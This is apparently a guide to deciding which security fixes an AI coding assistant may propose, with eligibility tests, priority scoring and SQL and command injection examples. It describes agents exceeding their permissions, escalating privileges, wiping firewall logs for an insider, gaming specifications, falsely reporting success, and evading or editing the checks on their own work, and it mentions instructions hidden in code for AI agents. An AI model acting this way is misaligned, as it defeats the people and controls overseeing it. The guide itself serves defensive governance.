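# Deciding which security fixes an AI assistant may handle, and which to exclude at first

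## What a security fix involves and what an AI assistant can do in it

Security remediation is the work of removing weaknesses from software and the systems that run it. In most organisations, a scanner, a tester or an outside researcher finds a weakness, someone opens a remediation ticket (a tracked request to remove it), and an engineer makes the change. AI assistants, which use language models to read these tickets and write code, now do part of this work. The code-hosting platform GitHub announced one in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). It writes a fix for a scanner's alert, typically in two to four minutes, and opens it for human review. Four months later, the rival platform GitLab let security managers switch on similar assistants across whole groups of projects at once. GitLab's *Cut your vulnerability backlog with agentic remediation* (2026) gives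 the speed of AI-assisted attackers as one reason for the release.

### One finding, from detection to closure

A web page that looks up users by name is vulnerable to SQL injection if its program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language used to query databases. A visitor can then type SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the example input `tom' or '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the page would fetch every user in the table.

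GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents the rule that detects the flaw in Python programs, and gives faulty and corrected versions of the line:

```
# faulty
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
# corrected
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", username)
```

In the faulty line, Python inserts the name before the database receives the command. In the corrected line, the program passes the command and the name separately and the database connector handles the quoting, so the visitor's text is treated as data. GitHub also shows an almost correct version that passes the name separately but keeps the quotation marks around the placeholder. That version is still vulnerable, and a hurried reviewer could easily approve it.

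**Detection.** A code scanner finds the flaw by analysing the source code without running it, a method called static application security testing (SAST). By default, GitHub's scanner runs periodically on the default branch (the main version of the code) and on each proposed change, according to GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*. The alert shows the offending line, the route by which the visitor's text reaches the query, and a severity score, which is 8.8 out of 10 for this SQL injection rule. GitHub's engineers set the score at the 75th percentile of scores for known vulnerabilities of the same type. Because the score describes SQL injection in general, an alert in an internal tool with three users gets the same 8.8 as one on a public login page.

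**Ticket and triage.** A person or a script turns the alert into a ticket. GitLab's *Vulnerability Management* describes an in-house tool that creates tickets and labels them with a severity and an owning team. The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the finding is real, how much it matters and who should fix it. Security staff usually lead this step. The *Vulnerability Management Process* of Sourcegraph, a code-search company, gives a member of the security team three business days to triage a finding, write it up if it is real, and bring in the code owner, the person or team responsible for that part of the code. Reports from outside researchers go through a longer process. In GitLab's *PSIRT Case Lifecycle*, a security analyst screens the report within five days. If the case is critical or high-severity, a security engineer then has ten more days to reproduce the flaw and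 score it.

Some tickets end at triage, when the reviewer dismisses the alert because the flaw is in test code or fixing it would take more effort than it is worth. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* explains that a dismissal closes the alert in every branch, stores the reason, and stops later scans from flagging the same code. A mistaken dismissal can therefore last longer than a mistaken fix, which the next scan may well catch.

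**Fix, test and review.** To fix the SQL injection, a developer corrects the line on a branch (a separate copy of the code) and opens a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. Others can then test and review the proposed change before it joins the main version. An automated pipeline runs the application's tests and repeats the scan, and then a second person reads the change. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), draft US guidance on secure development, suggests that the code owner review and approve every change that someone else makes. At GitLab, a security engineer also checks fixes in the cases that the product security team handles, and sends inadequate ones back to the developers.

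**Merge and deployment.** An authorised developer merges the change. An organisation can make the scan a required check, so that the platform blocks the merge until the scan passes. The team that runs the service then deploys the new version to production, the live environment that customers use. NIST recommends releasing updates in stages and keeping a way to return to the last working version.

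**Re-scan and closure.** A final scan should no longer find the flaw. But GitHub's alert status follows the default branch, so an alert can change to fixed at the merge while customers still use the old version. Whoever closes the ticket has to check the deployment separately. According to GitLab's *Vulnerability Page*, a resolved finding returns to the untriaged state if a scan detects it again.

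All these steps leave records, which together form an audit trail. NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* defines the term as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct a sequence of events. For the SQL injection fix, the trail would show which account changed the line, which tests passed, who approved the merge and when the new version went live.

### Where tickets come from

Code scanners find only some of the security issues in the queue. GitLab requires scans of its applications and infrastructure at least once a month and a penetration test by an outside firm every year. It also accepts reports from researchers and staff. The issues found in these ways require quite different kinds of change.

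A dependency scanner compares the outside libraries in an application with public lists of vulnerable versions. The usual fix is to raise a version number in one file, though a developer may also have to adapt code that relied on the old version's behaviour. Container scanners similarly check the packaged image an application ships in, and the fix is often to rebuild the image with newer components.

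A secret scanner searches code for secrets, which are values that give access to whoever holds them, such as the password the example's web page uses to log in to its database. Deleting the password from the file doesn't stop someone who has already copied it from using it. An engineer has to cancel the password at the system that accepts it, issue a new one, and supply the new one to every program that needs it.

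Cloud configuration checks compare a cloud account's settings with recommended ones. Microsoft's glossary of cloud terms lists these checks under cloud security posture management. The fix is to change a setting, such as by narrowing a firewall rule or closing a storage folder to the public. Host scanners examine the operating systems and databases on servers, and resolving their tickets usually requires a patch and sometimes a restart.

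In a penetration test, hired specialists attack the system as an intruder would, then report what they found and recommend fixes, which can be as large as a redesign. They may find that a customer can open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address, and there may be no single faulty line of code behind the flaw. Czarniak (2026) argues in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, that such flaws are hard for a language model to judge because they depend on business intent that nobody wrote into the source code.

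The source of a ticket also tends to determine who fixes it. At GitLab, development groups fix software, the reliability team fixes infrastructure, and an infrastructure security team fixes cloud policy. The available AI assistants cover these kinds of fixes unevenly. GitHub's feature works on code scanning alerts, and the feature described in GitLab's *Resolve vulnerabilities with AI* accepts only SAST findings of listed types, such as SQL injection.

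### Four levels of involvement

What an assistant may do on a ticket matters as much as which tickets it receives. Its possible permissions fall into four levels, which differ in what the assistant reads and what it can change.

| Level | What the assistant typically reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | The finding: its title, type and location | Nothing |
| Draft | The finding and the code around it, often the whole file | Nothing; a person may use or discard its text |
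| Propose | Files across the repository, with test and scan results | A separate branch and a pull request |
| Apply | All of the above, and often the state of the live system | The main branch, a live setting or the ticket's status, without a person's approval of that change |

At the explain level, the assistant summarises the SQL injection, describes how an attacker could use it and suggests a remedy. It needs little information to do this. GitLab's *Explain vulnerabilities with AI* lists the finding's title, its identifiers and the filename as the data sent to the outside model.

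Drafting a fix takes more context, so GitLab's resolution feature sends the model the entire file that contains the flaw. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a feature that also drafts fixes, producing a single suggestion in one step for a developer to review and apply. The developer can turn that suggestion into a pull request with one more click, so whether the assistant is drafting or proposing a fix depends on who opens the request.

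An assistant at the propose level opens the pull request itself. GitHub's newer feature explores the codebase beyond the affected file, writes a fix, repeats the scan, revises the fix if necessary and then opens a draft pull request. The repeated scan uses GitHub's standard set of rules, which includes the SQL injection rule, so the assistant can confirm that this alert has gone. GitHub warns that the assistant cannot do the same for alerts from an organisation's own rules or from the extended set. A clean scan also does not prove that the page still finds the right user. GitLab asks reviewers to check that existing functions still work, and how often AI-written fixes pass such checks is an empirical question.

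Apply means that the change takes effect before any person has approved it. The GitHub and GitLab features do not do this. GitLab lets managers choose whether its assistants start automatically or on demand, but either way the fix goes through the same approvals as any other change, and GitLab states that neither developers nor assistants can bypass them. Czarniak likewise says that assistants running in a pipeline should only open pull requests, and that an engineer should review each one before the merge. Dismissing an alert also belongs at the apply level, even though it alters no code, because it removes a weakness from the list that people work from.

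The levels also require different entitlements. An entitlement is a permission that an identity holds, and Microsoft counts both people and programs as identities. For example, the assistant's account might have permission to open pull requests in the billing team's repository. If the same account can also merge them, no technical control keeps the assistant at the propose level.

### What "excluded" can mean

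If a rule lists production firewall settings as excluded, one team may think the assistant must never see such a ticket, which would bar all four levels. Another team may bar only propose and apply, and let the assistant explain the finding and draft a new setting, which a network engineer then checks and enters by hand. Both policies are reasonable, but the rule has to state which one applies.

Explaining and drafting change nothing, but the stricter reading still has a purpose because the assistant can expose sensitive data when it reads code. Suppose the file with the SQL injection also contains the database password a few lines up. By GitLab's account of what it sends, a request for an explanation would not include the password, but a request for a draft would send the whole file, password included, to an outside company. Czarniak advises organisations to filter out personal, health and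 other sensitive data before it reaches the model, and to require the model's provider to agree to retain nothing.

Tickets need similar care, because a good one explains how to exploit the vulnerability. GitLab's *Engaging with Security* tells staff to mark a new issue confidential whenever they are unsure whether it describes a vulnerability. If an assistant opens a pull request in a public project, anyone can read the flaw and the intended fix before the fix is live. GitLab recommends working in a private copy of the project instead.

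An organisation that adopts an assistant must therefore decide which kinds of ticket the assistant may see and how far it may go on each. The organisation must then check whether the assistant's actual permissions and the records of its work match that decision, and determine what evidence would justify changing the decision.

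## How to decide whether a ticket is eligible

An eligibility rule is a written test for whether the assistant may work on a remediation ticket, and at what level of involvement at most. A sensible first version covers the propose level. If a ticket passes, the assistant may open a pull request for a person to review. If it fails, a person makes the change, although the organisation may still let the assistant explain the finding or draft a fix.

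The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This advice covers kinds of action, but a security manager has to decide about individual tickets. One way to do this is to exclude a few whole categories and then ask four yes-or-no questions about each remaining ticket.

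### The hard exclusions

At first, organisations commonly exclude tickets that involve privileged infrastructure, shared secrets or production configuration. Privileged infrastructure means systems that can grant access to, or take control of, other systems, such as the identity provider that handles logins. Shared secrets are passwords, keys or tokens that more than one person, service or environment relies on, so replacing one can break everything that uses it. Production configuration means the settings that control how a live service behaves, such as firewall rules, where a mistake can affect customers immediately.

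Most of these tickets would fail one of the four questions anyway. A separate list is still useful because a person or a script can apply it from the ticket's type, before the assistant has read any code or settings. It also leaves less room for argument. An engineer with a deadline may convince herself that a particular firewall change is easy to reverse, but she can't easily claim that it isn't a firewall change. However, the list also excludes harmless work, such as correcting a misspelt comment in a production settings file.

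### The four questions

| Question | What justifies a "yes" | A ticket that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can the team undo the change? | The team has rolled this service back before and knows how long that takes | A fix that deletes a database column |
| Can a test show that the fix worked? | One test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the existing tests still pass | An access flaw where nobody has written down who may see what |
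| Does the affected system have a known owner? | A named team confirms that it owns the system and will review the change | A service whose listed team no longer exists |
| Is the blast radius small enough? | A wrong change would affect one service, which the organisation could do without for a few hours | An update to a library that forty services load |

A team can easily undo a corrected SQL line by restoring the old line and redeploying, although this brings back the flaw. But if a fix deletes a database column, restoring the program does not restore the data. The time before anyone notices a mistake also matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) summarises a survey in which 58% of organisations said they take five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents with AI agents. A shop can reverse a faulty checkout change after five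 hours, but it can't recover the orders it lost in the meantime. Czarniak recommends automated rollback for AI-written patches that fail in production. A team that has never rehearsed a rollback on the affected service should answer "no" when asked whether a fix is easy to undo.

The question about tests needs evidence that the flaw is gone and that the program still does its job. For the SQL injection, a tester can send the malicious input to the old version, which returns every user, and then to the corrected version, which should return nothing. A search for a real user should still find that user. Running the attack on the old version first matters because a test that passes on both versions doesn't show that the fix worked. Czarniak recommends the same sequence for assistants that work in a pipeline. The pipeline reruns the original exploit against the patched code and runs the standard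 regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.

Some flaws have no such test at the outset. Czarniak distinguishes flaws with a "binary oracle", where the outcome is as clear as a crash or no crash, from flaws with an "architectural oracle", where someone has to know how the business is meant to work. The flaw that lets a customer open another customer's invoice is architectural, because some users, such as an accountant at a client firm, may be meant to have that access. A developer can sometimes resolve this by writing the intended access rules as tests, after which the ticket may be eligible. The developer should not simply accept tests that the assistant wrote along with its fix, because if the assistant misunderstood who may open an invoice, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding and still pass.

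Even a seemingly clear result can mislead. Czarniak describes a case where an agent's malformed attack crashes an unrelated background process and the agent reports success. A useful test therefore checks for the specific effect of the flaw, such as a list of users that the page should never return.

A known owner is a team that can judge the proposed change and repair the service if the change goes wrong. Organisations often record owners' names in a configuration management database (CMDB), an inventory of systems and how they relate. Czarniak warns that these records go stale. A listed name is therefore weak evidence of ownership until the team accepts the ticket. Vendors now try to identify owners automatically. GitLab (2026) describes a live map of an organisation's software that connects each finding with the team that owns the fix. This could save much searching, but the map can't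 show whether the team still has anyone who understands the service.

Blast radius is the set of systems and people that a wrong change would affect. This test considers the risk of the correction, rather than the harm an attacker could do through the flaw. An update to a shared library that forty services use would therefore fail, even if an attacker could do little with the flaw. A severe flaw could pass if its correction is one line in a page that nothing else depends on. To get a yes-or-no answer, the organisation has to set a limit in advance. Two reviewers are likely to apply "one service, with no login or payment functions" in the same way, but they may disagree about what counts as "low impact".

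### Why one "no" excludes the ticket

If a team averages its scores for the four questions, a ticket can pass despite a zero on one of them. Suppose a fix permanently deletes old customer records that an application exposes. It scores 100 each for its excellent tests, its responsive owner and its lack of effect on other services, but 0 for whether anyone can undo it. With equal weights the average is 75, which would clear a pass mark of 70. But if the assistant deletes the wrong records, neither the tests nor the owner can restore them.

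A good answer to one question can't offset a failure on another, because each question addresses a different kind of failure. A rollback limits the damage from a bad fix only if somebody notices the damage, which takes tests and an owner. A small blast radius limits how many people a bad fix can hurt, but it doesn't make the fix more likely to be right. The assistant's confidence can't offset a failure either. GitLab attaches a confidence score to each fix its assistant writes, and a high score might help a reviewer, but it doesn't make a change easier to reverse.

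Requiring a ticket to pass all four questions can exclude many tickets. If 90% passed each question, and the answers were independent, only about 66% would pass all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Each added question will probably exclude more tickets, so a team should be able to name the failure it prevents. An uncertain answer counts as "no" until someone resolves it. This follows the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation that agents, by default, stop and pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

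### Priority is a separate decision

Priority determines how soon someone should fix a weakness, while eligibility determines who or what may write the fix. The inputs overlap enough that teams can confuse the two decisions. Czarniak gives a sample formula for priority:

```
risk score = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat
```

Each input runs from 0 to 100, and an organisation can change the weights to suit its risk tolerance. The severity score is ten times the base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard rating of technical severity out of 10. The asset score is 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data and 25 for an internal one without sensitive data. The threat score is 100 if attackers relevant to the organisation are already exploiting the flaw, and 25 if an attack would be theoretical and highly complex.

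Suppose an internet-facing identity provider that holds customer data has a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, and attackers are exploiting it. The flaw's risk score is 0.20 × 98 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.40 × 100 = 99.6. The ticket belongs at the top of the queue, but the assistant may not handle it because of the hard exclusion for privileged infrastructure. A code flaw in an internal tool, with a CVSS score of 6.5 and asset and threat scores of 25 each, has a risk score of 13 + 10 + 10 = 33. That ticket can wait, but the assistant may propose a fix today if the ticket passes the four questions.

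A low score isn't enough to make a ticket eligible. Two more invented tickets, scored with the same formula, show why.

| Ticket | Severity, asset, threat | Risk score | May the assistant propose a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw in an internet-facing identity provider | 98, 100, 100 | 99.6 | No, privileged infrastructure |
| Exploited SQL injection in a public product search | 88, 100, 100 | 97.6 | Yes, if it passes the four questions |
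| Code flaw in an internal tool | 65, 25, 25 | 33.0 | Yes, if it passes the four questions |
| Weak setting on an internal production database | 40, 25, 25 | 28.0 | No, production configuration |

The product search ticket is nearly as urgent as the identity provider ticket, but its fix may be one line covered by a good test. The database setting has the lowest score of the four, but a wrong value could stop the service that depends on it. A team that used 50 as a cut-off would wrongly exclude the search ticket and accept the database one.

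Averaging the inputs is a reasonable way to set priority because the tickets compete for the same people. A moderate flaw under active attack may well deserve attention before a severe one that nobody can reach, so one input should be able to outweigh another. The score should also change as new information arrives. Czarniak gives a threat score of 75 to classes of flaw that autonomous AI agents can easily exploit. If the flaw in the internal tool turned out to belong to one of these classes, its risk score would rise from 33 to 53. Its deadline should then be earlier, but its eligibility stays the same because nothing about the fix has changed.

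Weighted scores are one of several tools for setting priority. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, publishes a decision tree for ranking its response to vulnerabilities. The tree is used to judge urgency, although it looks more like an eligibility rule than a formula does. Product settings that select tickets by severity, such as GitLab's presets, are also ways to judge urgency. Severity describes the flaw, so an organisation that uses such a setting still has to check separately whether it can test and undo the fix.

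### An invented backlog of 1,000 tickets

Suppose a company has 1,000 open remediation tickets. The numbers are invented, and a real backlog could look very different. Of these, 420 are for updating an outside library, 260 concern findings in the company's own code, 140 concern secrets, 110 concern production configuration and 70 concern privileged systems. The company starts by excluding all 140 secrets tickets because it does not yet know which secrets are shared.

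| Step | Tickets removed | Tickets left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole backlog | | 1,000 |
| Hard exclusions: secrets, configuration and privileged systems | 320 | 680 |
| Fixes that touch login code or deploy to privileged systems | 90 | 590 |
| Fixes without adequate tests | 210 | 380 |

The 680 tickets left after the hard exclusions are all labeled "dependency update" or "code finding". For 90 of them, the label doesn't show that the ticket involves a sensitive system. One is to update a harmless-looking text library that the login service loads. Another concerns a script that runs on the server that deploys every other application. To find such tickets, someone has to look up where the affected file is and where the program runs.

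A further 210 tickets have no adequate tests. If we assume for simplicity that all the rest have a known owner, a rehearsed rollback and a small blast radius, 380 tickets are eligible, or 38% of the backlog. A manager who applied only the hard exclusions would have given the assistant 680 tickets, 300 of them unsuitable.

Unlike the other excluded tickets, those that fail for lack of tests can become eligible with fairly little work. If developers write adequate tests for 100 of the 210, the eligible pool rises to 480 without any change to the rule. The tests also help the people who review the fixes.

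### Why the rule runs twice

The rule has to run when a ticket arrives and again on the files that the assistant changed. A ticket describes a weakness, and the assistant decides later how to remove it. An assistant working on the SQL injection might correct the faulty line, rewrite a shared database module that the login service uses, or edit the pipeline so that the scan no longer covers the file. Any of these changes could make the alert disappear, and the ticket would look the same in each case.

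The Cloud Security Alliance gives a similar example. An agent that resolves IT tickets has access to a cloud console, and while trying to fix an issue, it changes the configuration or raises its own privileges without authorisation. In the alliance's survey, 53% of organisations said their AI agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their intended permissions, and only 8% said their agents never do. These figures are self-reported and don't show how serious the overreach was or how many of the agents wrote security fixes. Still, they make it unwise to assume that an agent will stay within the scope of its ticket.

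A ticket's instructions can also grow after intake. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An intake check that looked only for the word "patch" would let the request through.

For a pull request, the second check can be a short program that compares the changed files with a list of protected locations. The list might include the login code, deployment scripts and production settings. It should also include the test and scan configuration and the eligibility rule itself, because an assistant that can edit those can alter the checks on its own work. If a changed file is in a protected location, the platform blocks the merge and the program then sends the ticket to a person. This follows the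 principle, described in GitLab (2026), that whoever writes a change, human or agent, can't waive the controls that evaluate it.

The comparison should run again after every revision. Assistants often revise a fix when a test fails, and a pull request that at first changed one harmless file may later include a deployment script. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same weakness in systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, where an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision.

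A failed second check should end the assistant's attempt, though the person who takes over can still use its diagnosis. If the assistant can try again, it may find a way around the protected file, for instance by copying the login code to a new location and editing the copy. That fix would pass the file check but make the program harder to maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming, and gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because its instructions are to keep a system running without interruption.

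An unprotected file may contain a function that the login service imports, and comparing file names against the list will miss that connection unless somebody has recorded it. The reviewer of a pull request therefore has to check what else uses the changed code. At the apply level there may be no pull request, so the second check has to examine each command before it runs. Such a check is much harder to build than one that compares file names.

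### Missing and wrong labels

Eligibility depends on labels such as the ticket's type, the affected system and its owner. If a label is missing, the ticket is ineligible until a person adds it. This rule will delay some simple fixes, but it also gives teams a reason to complete their records. Accepting tickets with missing labels would give the assistant the tickets the organisation knows least about.

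If a ticket lacks the information needed to decide whether it is eligible, the assistant should not supply that information itself and then act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An assistant that chooses the label "internal tool" over "login service" is in effect making that decision. A language model can still help if its guesses can exclude tickets but not make them eligible. If the model suggests that an ordinary-looking ticket concerns a secret, the ticket goes to a person. An excluded ticket that the model suggests is a code finding stays excluded until someone confirms it.

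Wrong labels are harder to deal with because the ticket looks normal. If 5% of the 380 eligible tickets in the invented backlog carried a wrong label, 19 unsuitable tickets would reach the assistant. The second check would catch those whose fixes touch a protected file but miss those whose owner or test record is out of date. It is better to take labels from live systems than from a form someone filled in. Czarniak recommends combining scanner and cloud check results to correct stale entries in the inventory. For example, a script could look up where a program currently runs and compare that with the ticket.

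When the ticket and the live data disagree, the stricter reading should apply until a person resolves the conflict. Free text needs particular caution because an outside researcher, or an attacker posing as one, can write a report that describes a login flaw as a cosmetic bug. Czarniak warns that attackers can also hide instructions to an AI agent in code comments and outside libraries, and advises teams to treat even their own codebase as untrusted input. Labels that a model infers from any of these sources are no more trustworthy than the sources themselves.

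Each mismatch and its cause are also worth recording. If the same inventory entry causes three wrong labels in a month, correcting the entry will do more good than correcting the tickets one by one.

### The objection about speed

One objection is that the rule assigns the most dangerous flaws to people, who work more slowly than the assistant, while attackers remain free to target any system. The identity provider ticket has the highest score of the four scored tickets, yet people have to fix it while the assistant handles an internal tool that could have waited.

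Data on attackers' speed give the objection some support. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the vendor released a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Defenders plainly have less time than they used to, although the times may vary widely, so the mean doesn't show that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch exists.

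Meanwhile, organisations have become slower to fix vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracks the ones in CISA's catalogue. The median time to fully resolve one rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell to 26% in 2025, from 38%. The data cover about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

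Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50% more of these critical vulnerabilities to patch than a year earlier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied more than a billion remediation records for the analysis. It also sells remediation software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the larger workload would explain the slowdown even if defenders worked as hard as before.

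Verizon also found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in the cloud accounts of outside suppliers. Half of the problems with multifactor authentication, the second step in a login, were resolved within a month. Fixing passwords and permissions is close to the work that the hard exclusions reserve for people, who were already slow at it.

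None of this shows that an assistant would have been quicker, because Verizon's published medians do not separate the time spent writing a fix from the time spent finding the affected machines, getting approval and waiting until the system can restart. For a flaw in a commercial product, the vendor writes the patch, so an assistant that writes code quickly would save the customer little time. The objection is stronger for a company's own code, where writing the fix is part of the delay, and much of that code can pass the eligibility rule.

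#### Diagnosis by the assistant and a fast human lane

An organisation can still use the assistant on an excluded ticket without letting it propose the change. For the identity provider, the assistant could summarise the vendor's warning, list the servers that run the affected version and draft the steps for installing and reversing the patch. An engineer then checks the draft and makes the change. Czarniak makes a similar distinction for incident response, where AI tools may speed up triage and recommend policy, but only well-defined, pre-tested workflows may carry out actions.

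Czarniak recommends using AI agents to search in-house login services for flaws, because a failure there would do enough damage to justify having people check the results. An organisation can therefore use AI heavily to find and understand weaknesses in a system whose code the assistant may not change. This works only if the assistant may still explain and draft for excluded tickets, which an organisation may not want when a ticket contains a live password.

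The second part is a faster process for excluded tickets, run by people. It needs an engineer on call who has the necessary access, a second person who can approve an emergency change at short notice, and a deadline that depends on the risk score. The engineer can use a script that the team wrote and tested beforehand to install a patch on two hundred servers. Unlike an assistant, the script follows the same steps each time. If the team misses a deadline, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk should do so in writing, as Czarniak recommends for exceptions to patching deadlines.

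The assistant's work on ordinary tickets can free people for this lane. Suppose each ticket in the invented backlog takes a person four hours to fix, and reviewing an assistant's pull request takes one. Fixing all 1,000 by hand would take 4,000 hours. If the assistant handles 380, people spend 2,480 hours on the other 620 and 380 hours on reviews, a total of 2,860. The 1,140 hours saved would be enough to fix another 285 tickets by hand. If poor fixes raise the average review time to three hours, the saving falls to 380 hours.

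#### What the reply leaves unsolved

When attackers exploit a flaw a week before the vendor releases a patch, a fast lane has nothing to install. The useful response is to contain the system, for example by taking it off the internet. Containment changes production configuration, so it also falls to people. They can prepare by testing the containment script in advance.

The assistant may also save time for the wrong people. Where separate teams fix software and infrastructure, as at GitLab, an assistant that takes over library updates helps the developers first. If only three engineers know how to patch the identity provider, they still have to do all of that work, and they may now have to check the assistant's diagnoses too.

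The lane is fast only while it holds few tickets. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI-generated reports are arriving faster than people can triage them, and links the resulting backlog to the closure of some reporting programmes, including the one for the open-source tool cURL. In the invented example, 620 tickets remain with people, and they can't all be emergencies. A company might reserve the lane for tickets with risk scores above 90, but it would have to accept that the rest will wait, possibly for months.

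The organisation's own statistics can hide that wait. GitLab's new chart of the average time to fix a vulnerability covers a company's own code and its outside libraries, the kinds of ticket an assistant is most likely to handle. It counts only vulnerabilities found in the 90 days before each week. The average could fall while tickets for leaked passwords and firewalls grew older. The company needs a separate figure for the age of excluded tickets, weighted towards those with the highest risk scores.

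Urgency will also create pressure to make exceptions to the rule. When attackers are exploiting a flaw and the on-call engineer isn't answering, letting the assistant make the change may seem less risky than waiting, and occasionally it may be. A named person should make that decision for the single ticket and record the reason. A general exception for urgent tickets would undo the rule where it matters most, because urgency doesn't make an exploited flaw in an identity provider easier to test or its fix easier to reverse.

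## Which fixes to admit first

Small updates to outside libraries and repairs to local code flaws with a well-known remedy suit a first scope. The assistant changes only a few lines, and the team can test whether the change worked and undo it within minutes. Such tickets are also plentiful. In the invented backlog, all 680 tickets left after the hard exclusions were labelled "dependency update" or "code finding". Some of these should still wait, because "dependency update" also covers upgrades that force developers to rewrite parts of the application, and "code finding" also covers mistakes in access permissions.

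### A library update within a major version

Most libraries give each release a three-part version number, such as 2.4.1. By a common convention, maintainers raise the last part (the patch version) for a repair, the middle part (the minor version) for a new feature that leaves existing uses intact, and the first part (the major version) for a change that may break programs that use the library. An update from 2.4.1 to 2.4.3 should therefore need no change to the application's own code, though maintainers sometimes misjudge which changes are safe. GitLab's feature request *Intelligent Dependency Management with AI* reports that, in its author's experience, minor versions sometimes broke code too.

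Suppose an expenses application uses an invented library, SheetReader 2.4.1, to read uploaded spreadsheets. A spreadsheet file can contain an instruction to insert text from another file, and SheetReader 2.4.1 follows it even when the other file is on the company's server. An attacker can upload a spreadsheet with an instruction to insert the server's settings file, then read the settings in the resulting table. The maintainers fixed the flaw in 2.4.3 and also offer a new major version, 3.0.

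The assistant chooses 2.4.3, the lowest fixed version in the same major line. It raises the version number in the application's list of libraries and regenerates the lock file, which records the exact version of every library, including those that SheetReader uses. The reviewer should read the changes to the lock file, because a one-line update can bring in new versions of several other libraries.

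**The flaw is gone.** A repeated dependency scan shows only that the new version number isn't on the list of vulnerable ones. For a stronger test, a developer puts a harmless file containing a made-up word on a test server, then uploads a spreadsheet that refers to that file. The word appears in the expenses table with version 2.4.1 but not with 2.4.3. This test would also reveal if the application still loads an old copy of SheetReader that came with another component.

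**The program still works.** The developer uploads ten ordinary expense claims to both versions and compares every row. Suppose version 2.4.3 also changes how the library reads dates, so that 03/04/2026 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April. The build succeeds and the attack fails, but the application now assigns claims to the wrong month. A test with a date of 25 April would miss the error, since no month has the number 25. If the error reaches production, the team can restore version 2.4.1 quickly, but somebody still has to correct the claims that came in meanwhile.

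GitLab's *Dependency scanning auto-remediation* describes a feature that, by default, ignores fixed versions less than seven days old. The wait gives other users time to discover a faulty release, but it also gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw in the old one. If attackers are already exploiting it, a person can install the new version sooner.

### A local code flaw with a known remedy

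Command injection resembles SQL injection, except that the visitor's text reaches the server's command line. Suppose a photo site runs a small program, here called `thumbnail`, on each uploaded picture:

```
# faulty
subprocess.run("thumbnail " + name, shell=True)
# corrected
subprocess.run(["thumbnail", name])
```

The faulty line builds a command as text and gives it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command. If a visitor names a picture `cat.jpg; touch marker.txt`, the server makes the thumbnail and then runs the visitor's second command, which creates an empty file. The corrected line bypasses the shell and passes the whole name, including the semicolon, to `thumbnail` as a single value.

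The attack test uploads that picture and looks for `marker.txt`. The file appears with the old code but not with the new code. The function test uploads an ordinary picture and checks that a thumbnail of the right size exists.

A reviewer also needs to know that the fix breaks the page where the site's administrators rebuild all thumbnails at once. That page sends the name `*.jpg`. The shell used to replace the star with a list of every picture, but the corrected line looks for one picture literally called `*.jpg`. By default, Python raises no error when the command fails, so the page may report success without rebuilding anything. A visitor can also still name a picture `--delete-original`, which `thumbnail` might read as an option. Many command-line programs accept a double dash before the name to prevent this, and the developer can add one.

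The assistant's fix therefore passes both tests but breaks one feature and leaves a lesser flaw open. Both problems are easy to find because the change is one line and a reviewer can search for every place that calls the changed code. Czarniak recommends the same limit for assistants in a developer's editor, allowing only small syntax-level fixes because changes across many files often break an application's logic. For assistants that run in a pipeline, Czarniak would also allow complex fixes across a whole repository, with tests and an engineer's review. An organisation with no record of its own with the assistant has reason to start with the narrower limit in both the editor and the pipeline.

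### Flaws that depend on business intent

In Czarniak's terms, command injection has a binary oracle, because `marker.txt` either exists or doesn't, while an authorisation error has an architectural oracle. Czarniak applies this distinction to agents that check whether a finding is real, but it matters at least as much when an agent writes the fix.

Suppose anyone who knows the web address of a company's salary report can open it without logging in. One fix requires a login, and another requires membership of the human resources team. The obvious attack test tries to open the report without logging in. Both fixes pass it, but the first lets every employee read everyone's salary. The test only checks that a person who isn't logged in is refused, while the correct fix also depends on which of the company's hundreds of employees should have access.

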